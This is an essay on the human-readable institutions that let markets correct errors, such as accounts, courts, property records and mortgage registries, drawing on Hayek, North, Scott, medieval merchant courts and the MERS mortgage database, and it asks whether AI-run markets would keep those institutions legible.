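# The human-readable institutions behind self-correcting markets, and whether AI-run markets would keep them

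## How markets correct errors, and what they need besides prices

Markets move resources between uses through prices, and they also end some uses. A firm that turns good timber into chairs nobody wants loses money. If the losses continue, the firm closes and the timber goes to someone else. In this process, called error correction, a mistaken use of resources produces losses that stop it. Error correction is largely why economists call markets self-correcting, and it can work even though no participant understands the whole economy.

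Correcting errors in a market depends on much besides prices. Somebody has to own the timber or owe money for it. Somebody has to add up what the chairs cost, and whoever lent the money has to be able to see the total and ask for repayment. Prices work within accounts, disclosure rules, property records, courts and central banks, which are a market's supporting institutions. For most of their history only people used these institutions, so they exist in forms that people can read and argue over. In an AI-run market, AI systems would make most decisions on pricing, trading and management, whoever legally owned the firms. These systems might not need balance sheets or published court judgments in a form that people could follow. Whether that would matter depends on what the supporting institutions contribute now.

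### Hayek's tin

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), gives the classic account of what prices do. Hayek was arguing against central planning, which Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had defended by proposing that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for an entire economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) retell this debate in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* because they think AI may weaken Hayek's side of it. Hayek replied that no board could ever have the information, because much of it is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. Nobody can send this knowledge to a central office as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters. The person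 on the spot therefore has to decide, but that person knows little about the rest of the economy and needs some way to learn enough to fit in with it.

Hayek answers with an example about tin. A new use for tin has appeared somewhere in the world, or a source of supply has failed. He deliberately doesn't say which, because the users of tin don't need to know. They need to know only that some of the tin they used to consume now earns more elsewhere, and they can learn that from a higher price. The few people who know of the new demand switch tin over to it. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. A price signal is a price, or a change in one, that leads buyers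 and sellers to use more or less of something in this way. Hayek called the price system "a kind of machinery for registering change", and compared the producer to an engineer watching a few dials.

Hayek did not claim that these adjustments are perfect, and he thought they worked less well as prices grew more rigid. His tin example is also about a change in scarcity rather than a mistake, so it doesn't explain what happens to a manager who keeps wasting tin after its price rises. He comes close to this problem when he remarks how easily an inefficient manager can fritter away the margin on which profit rests. But the waste will stop only if someone bears the cost and someone notices it. Near the end of the essay, Hayek quotes Leon Trotsky's admission that "economic accounting is unthinkable without market relations". The converse seems at least as important here, because market relations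 without accounting would still produce prices, but it is much less clear that they would stop anybody's mistakes.

### Four steps, and an institution behind each

In *Institutions* (1991), the economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". These include formal rules, such as constitutions and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs and taboos. His *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* defines them more briefly as "the rules of the game in a society". North uses game theory to explain why they are needed. People usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's record and are few in number. Without those conditions, cheating becomes worthwhile, and most dealings in a modern economy lack them.

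Prices alone are not enough, as North's description of the *suq*, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East, shows fairly clearly. Buyers and sellers there haggle over the price in each of an enormous number of small, separate transactions. But nobody publishes price quotations or production reports, and weights and measures are only partly standardised. Traders look for partners they can return to, and they make money by knowing more than the person they are dealing with. Bazaars of this kind have lasted for thousands of years without developing the institutions that would make trading cheaper.

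Four things have to happen before a market corrects a mistake. First, an owner has to bear the loss, which requires property rights. If the timber had no particular owner, wasting it leaves no particular person poorer. Ownership also has to last. North points out that a capital market will not develop where rulers can seize assets or change their value at will. Property records establish who the owner is, and they are among what the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto calls "economic facts".

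Then outsiders have to see the loss. An owner who is losing money may not know it, or may prefer not to, and most sizable firms run partly on other people's money. Accounts summarize a year's dealings in a few figures, and disclosure rules require firms to show those figures to outsiders.

A lender who has seen the loss must also be able to act on it, such as by calling in the loan or taking the collateral, and this usually requires courts that enforce promises. Among neighbours, the threat of shunning a cheat may be enough. North argues that it is not enough among strangers, and that without impersonal enforcement, people would gain so much from breaking their word that complex exchange could not develop.

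Lastly, sums of money have to stay comparable over time, and payments have to be final. Suppose a firm spends 100 on materials in January and sells its product for 110 in December, after all prices have doubled. Its books show a profit of 10, but it cannot afford to buy the same materials again. Comparing the two sums reveals the loss only if the currency has kept roughly the same value between the two dates. Similarly, a borrower has not repaid a debt if the payment can later be reversed. A central bank supports both conditions by trying to keep the currency's value steady and by providing the money in which banks settle what they owe each other.

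The institutions that support markets are expensive. North cites an estimate, from his work with John Wallis, that carrying out transactions accounted for 25 percent of American national product in 1870 and 45 percent in 1970. This is only a loose measure of what those institutions cost, because it also counts trade, banking and insurance. Still, its size suggests that markets need more than prices.

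### A loss that nobody sees

For example, if a firm spends 100 making chairs and sells them for 90, it loses 10. Its lender sees the loss in the accounts and withdraws its funding, so production stops and the mistake costs 10 in total.

Suppose the same firm has the same chairs and the same prices, but its accounts put the cost at 85. It could, for example, record 15 of the year's running costs as equipment, so that money it has spent appears as something it owns. The accounts now report a profit of 5, so the lender funds ten times the output. The firm spends 1,000, takes in 900 and loses 100, while its books, kept in the same way, report a profit of 50.

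| | Accurate accounts | Understated costs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | 100 | 100 |
| Reported cost | 100 | 85 |
| Sales | 90 | 90 |
| Reported result | loss of 10 | profit of 5 |
| Lender's response | withdraws | funds ten times the output |
| Actual loss on the next round | none | 100 |

(If anything 100 is too low, since a tenfold supply of unpopular chairs would probably sell for less than 90 a batch.)

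Throughout, the firm paid the going rate for timber, and its customers paid what they thought the chairs were worth. These prices corrected nothing, because a loss is the difference between two sums of prices, and outsiders learn of it only when someone does the subtraction honestly and shows the result.

The problem is worse if the firm uses tin, because its tenfold purchases push up the price. Every other user then economises without knowing why, as Hayek described, and tin moves from firms that were using it well to a firm that is wasting it. The price rises in the same way whether the extra demand comes from a valuable new use or from a false entry in a ledger. The system's great strength is that users can respond to a real change without knowing its cause, but this also means that they spread the error when the cause is a mistake.

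The firm will eventually run out of cash, as a defender of markets could fairly point out, because it spends more than it takes in and survives only as long as lenders cover the difference. A rival who knows the trade may also find a cost of 85 implausible, which is the kind of dispersed knowledge Hayek had in mind. But the rival needs a published figure to doubt and some way to act on that doubt. Without those, the error isn't corrected until the firm goes bankrupt, and losses grow in the meantime.

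### What it means for a record to be legible

The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word "legible" its present use in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He wrote that early modern states made the societies they governed legible by imposing permanent surnames, standard measures and land surveys, so that an official who had never visited a village could tell who lived there and what they held. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77" because several other nearby towns have Durham Roads of their own.

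Land buyers and investors also needed such records, as tax collectors and dispatchers did. Scott notes that land maps were of little use to villagers, who already knew who held the meadow by the river, but spread where land changed hands often. The Dutch mapped early, partly because investors in drained land wanted to know in advance which plot they would get. An outsider with no map has to trust a local guide, who can mislead him. The chair maker's lender was in a similar position because it relied on the firm's own bookkeeper.

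A record is legible here if it is in a form that a competent outsider can read, check and dispute. Error correction depends on all three, whereas Scott's officials mostly cared about reading. A record that is clear to one group can also be unreadable to another. In colonial Vietnam, French land titles were clear to administrators but indecipherable to most of the people who farmed the land, and some of the clerks who mastered the paperwork became landlords of whole villages.

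Scott did not admire legibility for its own sake, and he thought markets simplified the world at least as ruthlessly as states. He says his book is not an argument for the unfettered markets that Hayek wanted. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) points out another difference between Scott and Hayek. Scott's planners respond to their lack of knowledge by reshaping society until they can know it, and they often succeed. The people being recorded adjust too, since anyone whose money depends on a record has a reason to make it come out in their favor. When France taxed houses by counting doors and windows, peasants built houses with as few of either as possible.

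An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute groups Hayek's prices with Scott's registers. It treats markets and bureaucracies as social technologies, meaning systematic ways of organising relations between people, and argues that each works by compressing a complicated reality into a summary that people can act on. It sees AI models as another such technology. Every summary leaves something out, and the omission tends to favour somebody. The essay takes an example from the historian William Cronon. Nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting each load. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for the better grade, and they kept the gain. Farmers could easily read the grade but had little power to contest it. They felt robbed and found it very hard to organise against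 a scheme that looked technical and was rigged in ways that were hard to explain.

### Grown law and readable law

Hayek would have said that nobody designed these institutions. In a 1967 paper, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), he wrote that law is much older than legislation or the organised state, and that a legislator's authority rests on ideas of justice that people already held. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Hayek* (2014) gives the everyday example of parking. The first driver to stop near a space that someone is leaving, and to signal towards it, gets the space. Other drivers respect this and move on, though no committee drew up the rule and no book contains it. English common law grew in a similar way on a much larger scale. Judges settled disputes one at a time by looking to earlier decisions, and these accumulated into a body of law that nobody had planned.

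Scholars disagree somewhat about how far Hayek meant to take this. Barry (1982) asks whether the rules underneath a market can arise spontaneously or must be designed, and observes that Hayek allowed for general codes of law in an earlier book but later put almost all his emphasis on law that grows. Even so, one part of Hayek's *Law, Legislation and Liberty* is titled "Why grown law requires correction by legislation". Servant (2018), in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design*, argues that Hayek's preference for grown institutions is consistent with his wish for a designed constitution.

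Error correction does not depend on who wins this argument, because whether somebody designed the supporting institutions is a separate question from whether people can read them. Nobody designed the common law as a whole, yet any lawyer can look up a decision and argue that the judge got it wrong. Engineers design large language models with great care, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that the categories such a model forms internally are often obscure and may match no human concept. The parking rule grew without a designer and is unwritten, so it works among drivers who all know it but does not help a stranger much. For the lender in the example above, it makes no difference whether bookkeeping came from a committee or from centuries of merchants' habits, as long as an outsider can go through the books.

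Hayek's work raises a stronger objection. If users of tin can do the right thing in ignorance, perhaps no one needs to understand the accounts. Hayek quotes with approval the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances by extending the operations we can perform without thinking about them. I think that, on Hayek's own terms, most people don't need to understand the accounts.

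 X

A tin buyer doesn't need to understand the tin market as long as a lender to a wasteful competitor can find out that the competitor is losing money. A few people outside the firm must be able to check, and they need a reason to do so.

Institutions that evolved may also be easier to lose than designed ones, since nobody has a list of what they do. Scott mentions a related argument by the philosopher John Gray that liberalism rests on cultural and institutional capital it is bound to undermine. A market could in principle undermine its own records in the same way, if each firm found it cheaper to keep them in a form that only its own systems could use.

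### Three questions

For any record a market relies on, we can ask who could read it and who could contest it. If only the firm's own staff can reconstruct a figure, everyone else has to take their word for it, as the chair maker's lender did. The example of the Chicago farmers shows that a person can read a record and still have no practical way to get it changed.

Only real cases can show whether errors come to light sooner or later when a record becomes harder for people to read. The chair maker example suggests later, but it is invented and could have been written to show the opposite. A record that is harder to read might come with faster checking, by machines or by traders with money at stake, and errors might then surface sooner.

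## Medieval merchants and their judges: what trade between strangers requires

A lender who sees a loss in a firm's accounts still needs a way to get the money back. North thought strangers need impersonal enforcement for this, which today usually means a state court. Yet merchants traded across medieval Europe even though no ruler could pursue a debtor from Troyes to Genoa. New institutional economics, the school North helped found, studies the rules that make exchange possible. Its members have used the history of those merchants to find out how little enforcement trade needs.

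Their best-known case is the fairs of Champagne, a county east of Paris whose counts ruled it almost independently of France until 1285. Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, rotated among four towns, so merchants had a nearly continuous market (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011, *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*). Flemish and French traders sold cloth and wool there to Italians and Provençals, who brought spices and luxuries. In many of the bargains, a merchant showed a sample and promised to deliver more of the same quality later, when he might be several hundred miles away.

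### A judge who cannot make anyone pay

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how such promises could hold without a state to enforce them. Two traders meet, and each either deals honestly or cheats. The table gives one trader's profit.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trader is honest | 1 | −β |
| Trader cheats | α (more than 1) | 0 |

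Each trader earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. If they meet only once, both cheat and earn nothing, though each would have earned 1 if both had been honest.

Repeated dealing between the same two people can prevent this, because each has future business to lose. Milgrom and colleagues prove that it can also work in a community where the same pair seldom meets twice, as long as everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. A cheat's next partner can then punish him. But if traders know only their own dealings and never meet the same partner again, all of them cheat every time. Such a community lacks information rather than force, and the judge in the model supplies that information. Each round of trade goes as follows.

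1. Each trader may pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade.
3. A trader whose partner cheated may complain, at a cost of C, but only if he paid to ask beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards the victim damages of J.
5. The cheater pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which may be more than J because he loses something in turning land or goods into money.
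6. The judge permanently records any judgment that the cheater leaves unpaid, and from then on nobody deals honestly with him.

A trader who checks his partner's record helps everyone else punish cheats, but he would rather leave that expense to others. The rule about asking first gives him his own reason to pay for the check, because he cannot complain later unless he has asked.

For honest trade to last, a cheater has to prefer paying the judgment to losing his future business. That business brings him 1 − Q a round. If δ is what a unit of profit in the next round is worth today, all his later rounds together are worth (1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ). The judgment must also cost him at least the extra α − 1 that he made by cheating, and it must repay the victim for complaining. Put together, the conditions are:

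(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

The victim's original loss, β, does not appear. He has lost that money whether he complains or not, so it gives him no reason to spend more.

One set of numbers from the article shows how the conditions fit together. Cheating brings in 3 instead of 1, asking costs 0.5, complaining costs 1, a cheater loses half of whatever he hands over, and δ is 0.8. Future trade is then worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. A judgment of 1 just covers the cost of complaining, and it costs the cheater 2, which is exactly what he gained. So he pays, though only just. (The article's table lists the 2 as the judgment, but its formula fits only if 2 is what the cheater gives up and the victim receives 1.)

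Suppose complaining costs 1.2 instead. The judge would have to award at least 1.2, which would cost the cheater 2.4, and the cheater would rather give up future trade worth 2. Victims know this and don't complain. The judge's book then stays empty, as it would if everyone were honest, so an outsider who looked only at the book could not tell a sound market from one where victims had given up.

Any trader who pays the fee can read the record, but he learns only whether a judgment is outstanding, not why the judge made it. Traders in the model cannot appeal, and its basic version assumes that the judge never errs. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest trader by threatening a false entry. They find conditions under which the trader refuses to pay because he expects one bribe to lead to endless demands, so the judge gains nothing from the threat. They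 admit that it is harder to stop a trader with a real unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it. Both would profit, and the trader's next partner could not find out.

### The judges of Champagne worked for the count

The historians Edwards and Ogilvie argue that there were no private judges at the fairs. The fair-wardens who heard merchants' disputes were officials of the count, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The count also had four levels of ordinary courts. Merchants could also go to town courts, which depended on fees and so had good reason to attract foreigners, or to courts run by local religious houses. The priory's court at Provins was popular enough to sit until midnight on the last day of the autumn fair.

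Litigants could appeal against the wardens' rulings too. In 1306 a Genoese merchant took his case to the Parlement de Paris, the French king's high court, after the wardens dismissed his claim against another Italian. Merchants also put contracts under official seal, and Edwards and Ogilvie date the first known contract that the wardens witnessed to 1225. Unlike the trader in the model, a merchant at Champagne therefore had a written record and somewhere to dispute a ruling.

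Debtors who had left Champagne were harder to reach. After about 1260 the wardens of the fairs wrote to the authorities wherever the debtor was, and after at least three letters they could threaten to ban that place's merchants from the fairs. In 1299 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant of Prato. The mayor listened to the Florentine and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London rather than those of Florence, because London's court had failed to enforce the debt. The method was slow, and Florence once delayed the wardens for four years.

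Edwards and Ogilvie find no evidence that anyone used such bans to enforce merchants' contracts before 1260, though the fairs had been flourishing for eighty years. They argue that debtors paid in those years because a defaulter had to face Champagne's courts or stay away for good, and he could not find such profitable trade elsewhere. This is very close to the model's requirement that future trade be worth more than the judgment. Milgrom and colleagues also allowed that the local lord might appoint the judges and register and tax merchants' transactions, so the two accounts disagree less than they first seem to. The important difference is that the model needs every trader to check the record and join the boycott, whereas in Champagne only the creditor and the court had to know about the cheat. Milgrom and colleagues themselves think state courts eventually took over because they spared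 merchants the expense of keeping informed about each other.

Rulers could also ruin the fairs. Champagne came under the French crown in 1285, and in January 1297 Philip IV's officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the five best-documented fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9, and to 1,760 by about 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie blame royal policy, and the timing supports them. But war, heavy taxes on Italians and a ban on wool exports all came within a few years, while the fair courts kept sitting. The collapse is therefore better evidence that merchants needed safety from the ruler than that they needed courts to settle their disputes.

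### The Maghribi letters

The economist Avner Greif found a purer case of private enforcement among the Maghribis, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean. They sold goods through agents overseas, who could easily report a low price and keep the difference. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif used letters from a synagogue storeroom in Fustat, old Cairo, to argue that these traders formed a "coalition" whose members warned one another by letter about dishonest agents and stopped employing them.

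Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, call this account untenable and say that none of Greif's examples supports it. In an earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Was Avner Greif right about the Maghribi traders?* (2008), they argue that the Maghribis used formal legal mechanisms and went into business with outsiders.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that he never denied the traders used courts, and that his question is whether a court could make a distant agent keep his word. By his count, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts, and one of the four appears thirteen times in their footnotes. *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, his 2008 rebuttal, says that most of their court examples come from compulsory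 proceedings over dead traders' estates. As for outsiders, Greif finds evidence of at most ten Muslims among at least 550 agents and partners. In Genoa, by contrast, non-Genoese handled at least 18 percent of the money merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164.

Greif seems to have the stronger argument about courts and distant agents. His contrast between the Maghribis and Genoa is less secure because it relies on different kinds of sources. The Maghribis left mostly letters, which naturally contain gossip, while his figures for twelfth-century Genoa come from notaries' registers of contracts. He does cite a Genoese archive of letters in which nobody broadcast the details of a deal, but those letters date from the sixteenth century.

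One dispute from around 1040 shows a court and a boycott working together. Ya'qub ibn 'Allan, a merchant in Fustat, complained several times to the court there that Yahya, his agent in Tunisia, had kept the proceeds of a sale, but the court could not make Yahya pay. Yahya then wrote that people had turned against him and that those who owed him money were withholding it. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute this to a separate claim on his father's estate, while Greif thinks it arose from the dispute with Ya'qub. Either way, Yahya wanted the court to clear his name, not to award him money, and he promised to accept whatever it decided. According to Greif, courts served the Maghribis partly by making misconduct public and helping to settle what counted as misconduct.

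### Agreeing on what counts as cheating

In the 1990 model, everybody knows what counts as cheating. But in practice, cloth may be slightly thinner than the sample, and two honest buyers may disagree about whether that breaks the bargain. *What Is Law?* (2012), by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, addresses this problem with a model of one seller and two buyers. The seller will change his behavior only if both buyers stop buying, and each buyer has a private view of what is wrong. A buyer who boycotts alone gives up useful trade and changes nothing, so he needs to be fairly confident that the other will join him.

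Suppose joining a boycott costs each of two buyers 1 and is worth 3 to each if both join. A buyer should join only if he thinks the chance of the other joining is above one in three. If the dispute is over thin cloth and there is no agreed standard, he may well think the chance is lower. A ruling raises it close to certainty if both buyers know about the ruling and each knows the other will follow it.

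Hadfield and Weingast derive several familiar features of law from this need to coordinate. The statement of what counts as wrong has to be public, general enough to cover conduct nobody has seen before, and stable enough for today's buyer to count on it tomorrow. It should come from one authoritative source, because buyers who follow different rulings will not act together. Private judges, who sell decisions one at a time, have little reason to supply such a statement to everyone else. The process also has to be open to each buyer's own arguments, because a buyer whose circumstances the rules always ignore has little reason to take on the burden of enforcing them.

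The fairs fit this theory only in part. Edwards and Ogilvie report that legal historians have found no universal set of rules for contracts, although scholars once thought that European merchants shared a single code of their own, the "law merchant". The term usually referred to quick procedures and standards of proof, which varied from place to place. In Champagne, princely, town and church courts competed for cases, so trade evidently did not need a single court. Common rules and known routes of appeal may have been enough.

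This is the main theoretical argument for legible law, and most of it does not require human readers. Publicity, generality and stability require shared readers, but those readers can be machines. Suppose the two buyers are AI systems that send every delivery to the same classifier, a program that answers "breach" or "no breach". Each buyer can count on the other to act on the answer, and an AI seller could test a delivery on the classifier before shipping it. The boycott would work at least as well as it does among people, even if nobody could explain any of the rulings.

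Openness is harder to provide this way, because somebody has to be able to argue that a ruling is wrong. If the classifier misjudges a certain kind of cloth, every buyer shuns an honest seller at once, and no buyer dissents in a way that might expose the mistake. Another AI system might challenge the ruling, perhaps by showing that trivial changes to a delivery reverse it. But while people own the firms, they bear the loss, and an owner who can follow neither system has to guess which one to believe. If this argument is right, markets need human readers to contest rulings but probably not to coordinate on them.

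AI agents might not need a judge. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses agents that read each other's source code before they trade. In theory, two such agents can cooperate even if they meet only once, because each can make its own honesty depend on what it finds in the other's code. This would replace the judge's record, which is useful only if a cheat cannot come back under a new name. But Hadfield and Koh note that today's agents run on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that even their makers cannot be sure what goals they pursue. Reading such an agent's code would not reveal much about how it will behave, and it would not settle a dispute over whether the cloth was too thin.

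### Property, courts and growth since 1688

The best-known modern case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained firm control over the king's finances. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast argued that lenders trusted the government more once it could no longer change the terms of its debts at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s.

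This is a before-and-after comparison of one country, and critics have challenged it on two grounds. Gregory Clark's *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) found no break at 1688 in returns on land and other private assets, which suggests that private property was already secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh's *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution and moved with Dutch rates, so if lenders did reward the new constitution, they did so slowly.

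In *Unbundling Institutions* (2005), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson tried to separate two kinds of protection across former European colonies: protection of property against rulers and enforcement of private contracts. They measured the first by constraints on the executive and the risk of expropriation, and the second by how formal court procedure is, for example in collecting on a bounced cheque. Rich countries can afford better institutions of both kinds, so a simple correlation would prove little. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore used only the differences they could trace to colonial history. They predicted protection against rulers from the death rate among early settlers, since colonisers tended to build extractive governments where few Europeans could settle. They predicted court procedure from whether the legal system came from England.

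Protection against rulers had large effects on income, investment and credit, while contract procedure had little effect beyond the form of finance, such as the size of the stock market. Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is that people can get around a slow court by dealing with those they trust or by charging more, but no private bargain can stop a ruler from seizing their property. The history of the fairs fits this reasonably well, since merchants put up with slow debt collection but left after the seizures. The settler death rates are a weak point, though. David Albouy pointed out in 2012 that in an earlier study by Acemoglu, Johnson and James Robinson, which used the same kind of data, only 28 of 64 countries had rates from within their own borders. Counting court procedures also does not measure whether anyone can read the judgment.

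Studies within a single country find larger effects from contract courts. In the 1990s India set up special tribunals to recover bank debts. They opened at different times in different states and heard only claims above a fixed amount, so Sujata Visaria (2009), in *Legal Reform and Loan Repayment*, could compare loans at a large bank that were covered with loans that were not. The tribunals reduced late repayment by 28 percent, and interest rates on new loans fell by 1.4 to 2 percentage points. In Brazil, Jacopo Ponticelli and Leonardo Alencar (2016), in *Court Enforcement, Bank Loans, and Firm Investment*, studied a bankruptcy reform that strengthened the position of secured lenders everywhere at once. Borrowing, investment and output grew more in places with less congested courts.

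Ulf von Lilienfeld-Toal, Dilip Mookherjee and Visaria (2012), in *The Distributive Impact of Reforms in Credit Enforcement*, found that the Indian tribunals shifted credit from smaller firms to larger ones. They argue that stronger enforcement made big borrowers want to borrow more, but banks had only so much to lend, so small firms lost credit.

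## The private register that replaced county mortgage records

To enforce a mortgage, a court must know who holds it. In the United States, anyone could once look this up, at least roughly, at the county recorder's office. In the 1990s the mortgage industry moved much of that information into a private database. When millions of borrowers stopped paying after 2007, lenders often struggled to prove which of them had the right to foreclose.

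An American home loan consists of two documents. The promissory note is the borrower's promise to repay. The mortgage (or, in some states, a similar document called a deed of trust) gives the lender a claim on the house, which lets the lender foreclose, or force a sale, if the borrower defaults. Under an old legal rule, the mortgage goes with the note when the note is transferred, and a mortgage without the debt is worth nothing.

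### What the counties recorded

County recorders index deeds and mortgages by the names of the people who give and receive them. The law professor Christopher Peterson told Congress that they typically charge about $35 to record a mortgage (Peterson (2010), in *Written Testimony of Christopher L. Peterson*). Lenders paid the fee to protect their claims. If a company bought a mortgage without recording the transfer, called an assignment, the seller could sell it again, and a second buyer who did record the assignment would have the better claim.

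Recording each assignment with the county worked well enough while lenders kept most of their loans. But by the 1990s they were selling many of them for securitization, which pools mortgages in a trust and sells investors the income. A loan usually passes through several companies on its way into the trust, and each transfer meant another assignment to record. At busy times, some counties took more than a year to record one, according to *Remarks of R.K. Arnold* (2010). Arnold ran the company that the industry set up in response.

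That company's system is called Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, or MERS. Its owners included several large banks as well as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored buyers of home loans. The borrower names MERS as holder of the mortgage, as "nominee", or agent, for the lender and any later buyer of the loan. The county records this once. Members can then sell the loan to each other without a new public entry, because MERS still holds the mortgage. They record each sale in the MERS database under an 18-digit loan number, and the buyer confirms it.

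### One loan, four sales

Suppose lender A makes a loan that passes to B, C, D and finally E. Each buyer also takes over servicing, which means collecting the borrower's payments. The table uses Peterson's typical county fee for every document and the fees MERS charged in 2010.

| | County system | MERS |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the original mortgage | $35 | $35 |
| Registering the loan with MERS | none | $6.95 |
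| Four sales | $140 | $4.00 to $31.80 |
| Total | $175 | $45.95 to $73.75 |
| What the county index shows | A, B, C, D and E, in order | MERS, as nominee for A |

MERS saves between $101 and $129 on this loan, not counting members' annual fees and the cost of preparing the assignments. That is a small amount for one loan, but members had registered about 66 million loans by 2010.

Under the county system, a stranger could follow the loan from A to E and read a copy of each assignment. With MERS, the county records list only A and MERS, so the stranger has to ask someone else about the rest. A borrower could get the servicer's name from MERS by phone or online. From 2010 MERS would often name the loan's owner too, and Arnold reported that 97 percent of members had agreed to this. But Peterson found that for a securitized loan, MERS named only the trustee, usually a bank, and not the trust.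 MERS also kept no copies of the documents behind a sale.

The more serious difference was that a buyer who left an entry out of the county index could lose the mortgage to someone else, while the law attached no such penalty to a gap in the MERS database. Neither system strictly required an entry, but the county system gave each buyer a reason to keep the record complete, whereas MERS mostly relied on its members' cooperation.

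Arnold replied that nobody had ever been able to find the true owners of all interests in land from county records. Counties never recorded promissory notes, and assignments were often missing, inaccurate or misfiled. Arnold was partly right, and Peterson overstated the loss when he told Congress that there was no longer an authoritative public record of who owned land. The county index still held homeowners' deeds, but it no longer showed who held the mortgage. Levitin (2013) makes the same distinction in *The Paper Chase*, arguing that American law is clear about how to transfer a house and that the confusion is about how to transfer a mortgage on it.

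### Missing notes and mass-signed affidavits

Levitin estimates that more than seven million homes went through foreclosure or distressed sales between 2007 and 2013. Many borrowers challenged the lender's standing, meaning its legal right to bring the case. His rough search of a legal database found nearly 3,000 decisions since 2007 that mentioned standing, compared with fewer than 300 in the seven years before.

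Lenders often lacked the papers they needed. Peterson cites a study of bankruptcy cases by the law professor Katherine Porter, in which mortgage creditors failed to supply the promissory note 41 percent of the time. According to a filing to Florida's supreme court, cited by Lapidus (2012) in *What Really Happened*, companies often destroyed paper records after scanning them, to prevent confusion. Levitin (2010) told the Senate that by November 2010 people were asking whether defective transfers had left some mortgage-backed securities with no mortgages behind them.

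To foreclose through a court, a lender usually files an affidavit, in which someone swears to the facts of the loan. In the autumn of 2010 the public learned that employees of banks and servicers had been signing these in bulk without checking them, a practice known as robo-signing. Some of the signers were also officers of MERS. The company had only about 50 employees, but about 20,000 people at member firms and their law firms could sign documents as its vice presidents or assistant secretaries.

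Arnold said that MERS had suspended the robo-signers it found among its officers, and that the same people would have handled the foreclosures if MERS had not existed. From 2006, MERS required anyone foreclosing in its name to produce the note, which some states did not require. But a lender could avoid this rule by moving the mortgage out of MERS and foreclosing in its own name. Arnold said that most lenders did so, and that the rule was a major reason.

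In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general for about $25 billion, most of it for relief to borrowers. The servicers also agreed that anyone signing an affidavit would first check the facts in it. The settlement left the courts of each state to decide whether MERS could foreclose.

### How the courts ruled

The courts disagreed even about whether anyone had to notify MERS of a lawsuit. In a 2009 Kansas case, a bank foreclosed on a house that also had a second mortgage. The bank notified the second mortgage's original lender, whose name was in the county record, but not MERS or the bank that had since bought the second loan. The Kansas Supreme Court refused to reopen the case and observed that MERS left the public with no notice of who held the debt. Arkansas's supreme court reached a similar result that year. But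 in 2010 a federal court in Missouri held that failing to notify MERS had violated its constitutional right to due process.

Courts also disagreed about whether MERS could foreclose. Michigan's supreme court let it foreclose without going to court, and a federal court in Utah also ruled in its favor. Minnesota's supreme court did too, under a law the legislature had amended in 2004 to let nominees record documents and foreclose. But Maine's supreme court held in 2010 that MERS was not a mortgagee because it had no right to the debt. In 2012, Washington's supreme court and an Oregon appeals court barred it from using their states' out-of-court foreclosure procedures.

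Appeals courts in Florida and Ohio accepted that MERS could at least assign a mortgage to a lender that wanted to foreclose. This mattered more in practice, since most foreclosures relied on such assignments. A federal court in Arizona, hearing claims from several states together, found that the MERS system was not fraudulent.

Poor records could undo a foreclosure even when the mortgage was not in MERS's name. In January 2011, in *U.S. Bank v. Ibanez*, the highest court of Massachusetts ruled two such foreclosure sales invalid because the banks could not show that they had held the mortgages at the time. Later that year it held that someone who buys a house at an invalid foreclosure sale does not own it, so a gap in a mortgage's history could also affect who owned the house. In 2012 it ruled that a foreclosing lender must also have a right to the note, but applied this only to future sales,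 partly to avoid casting doubt on titles across the state.

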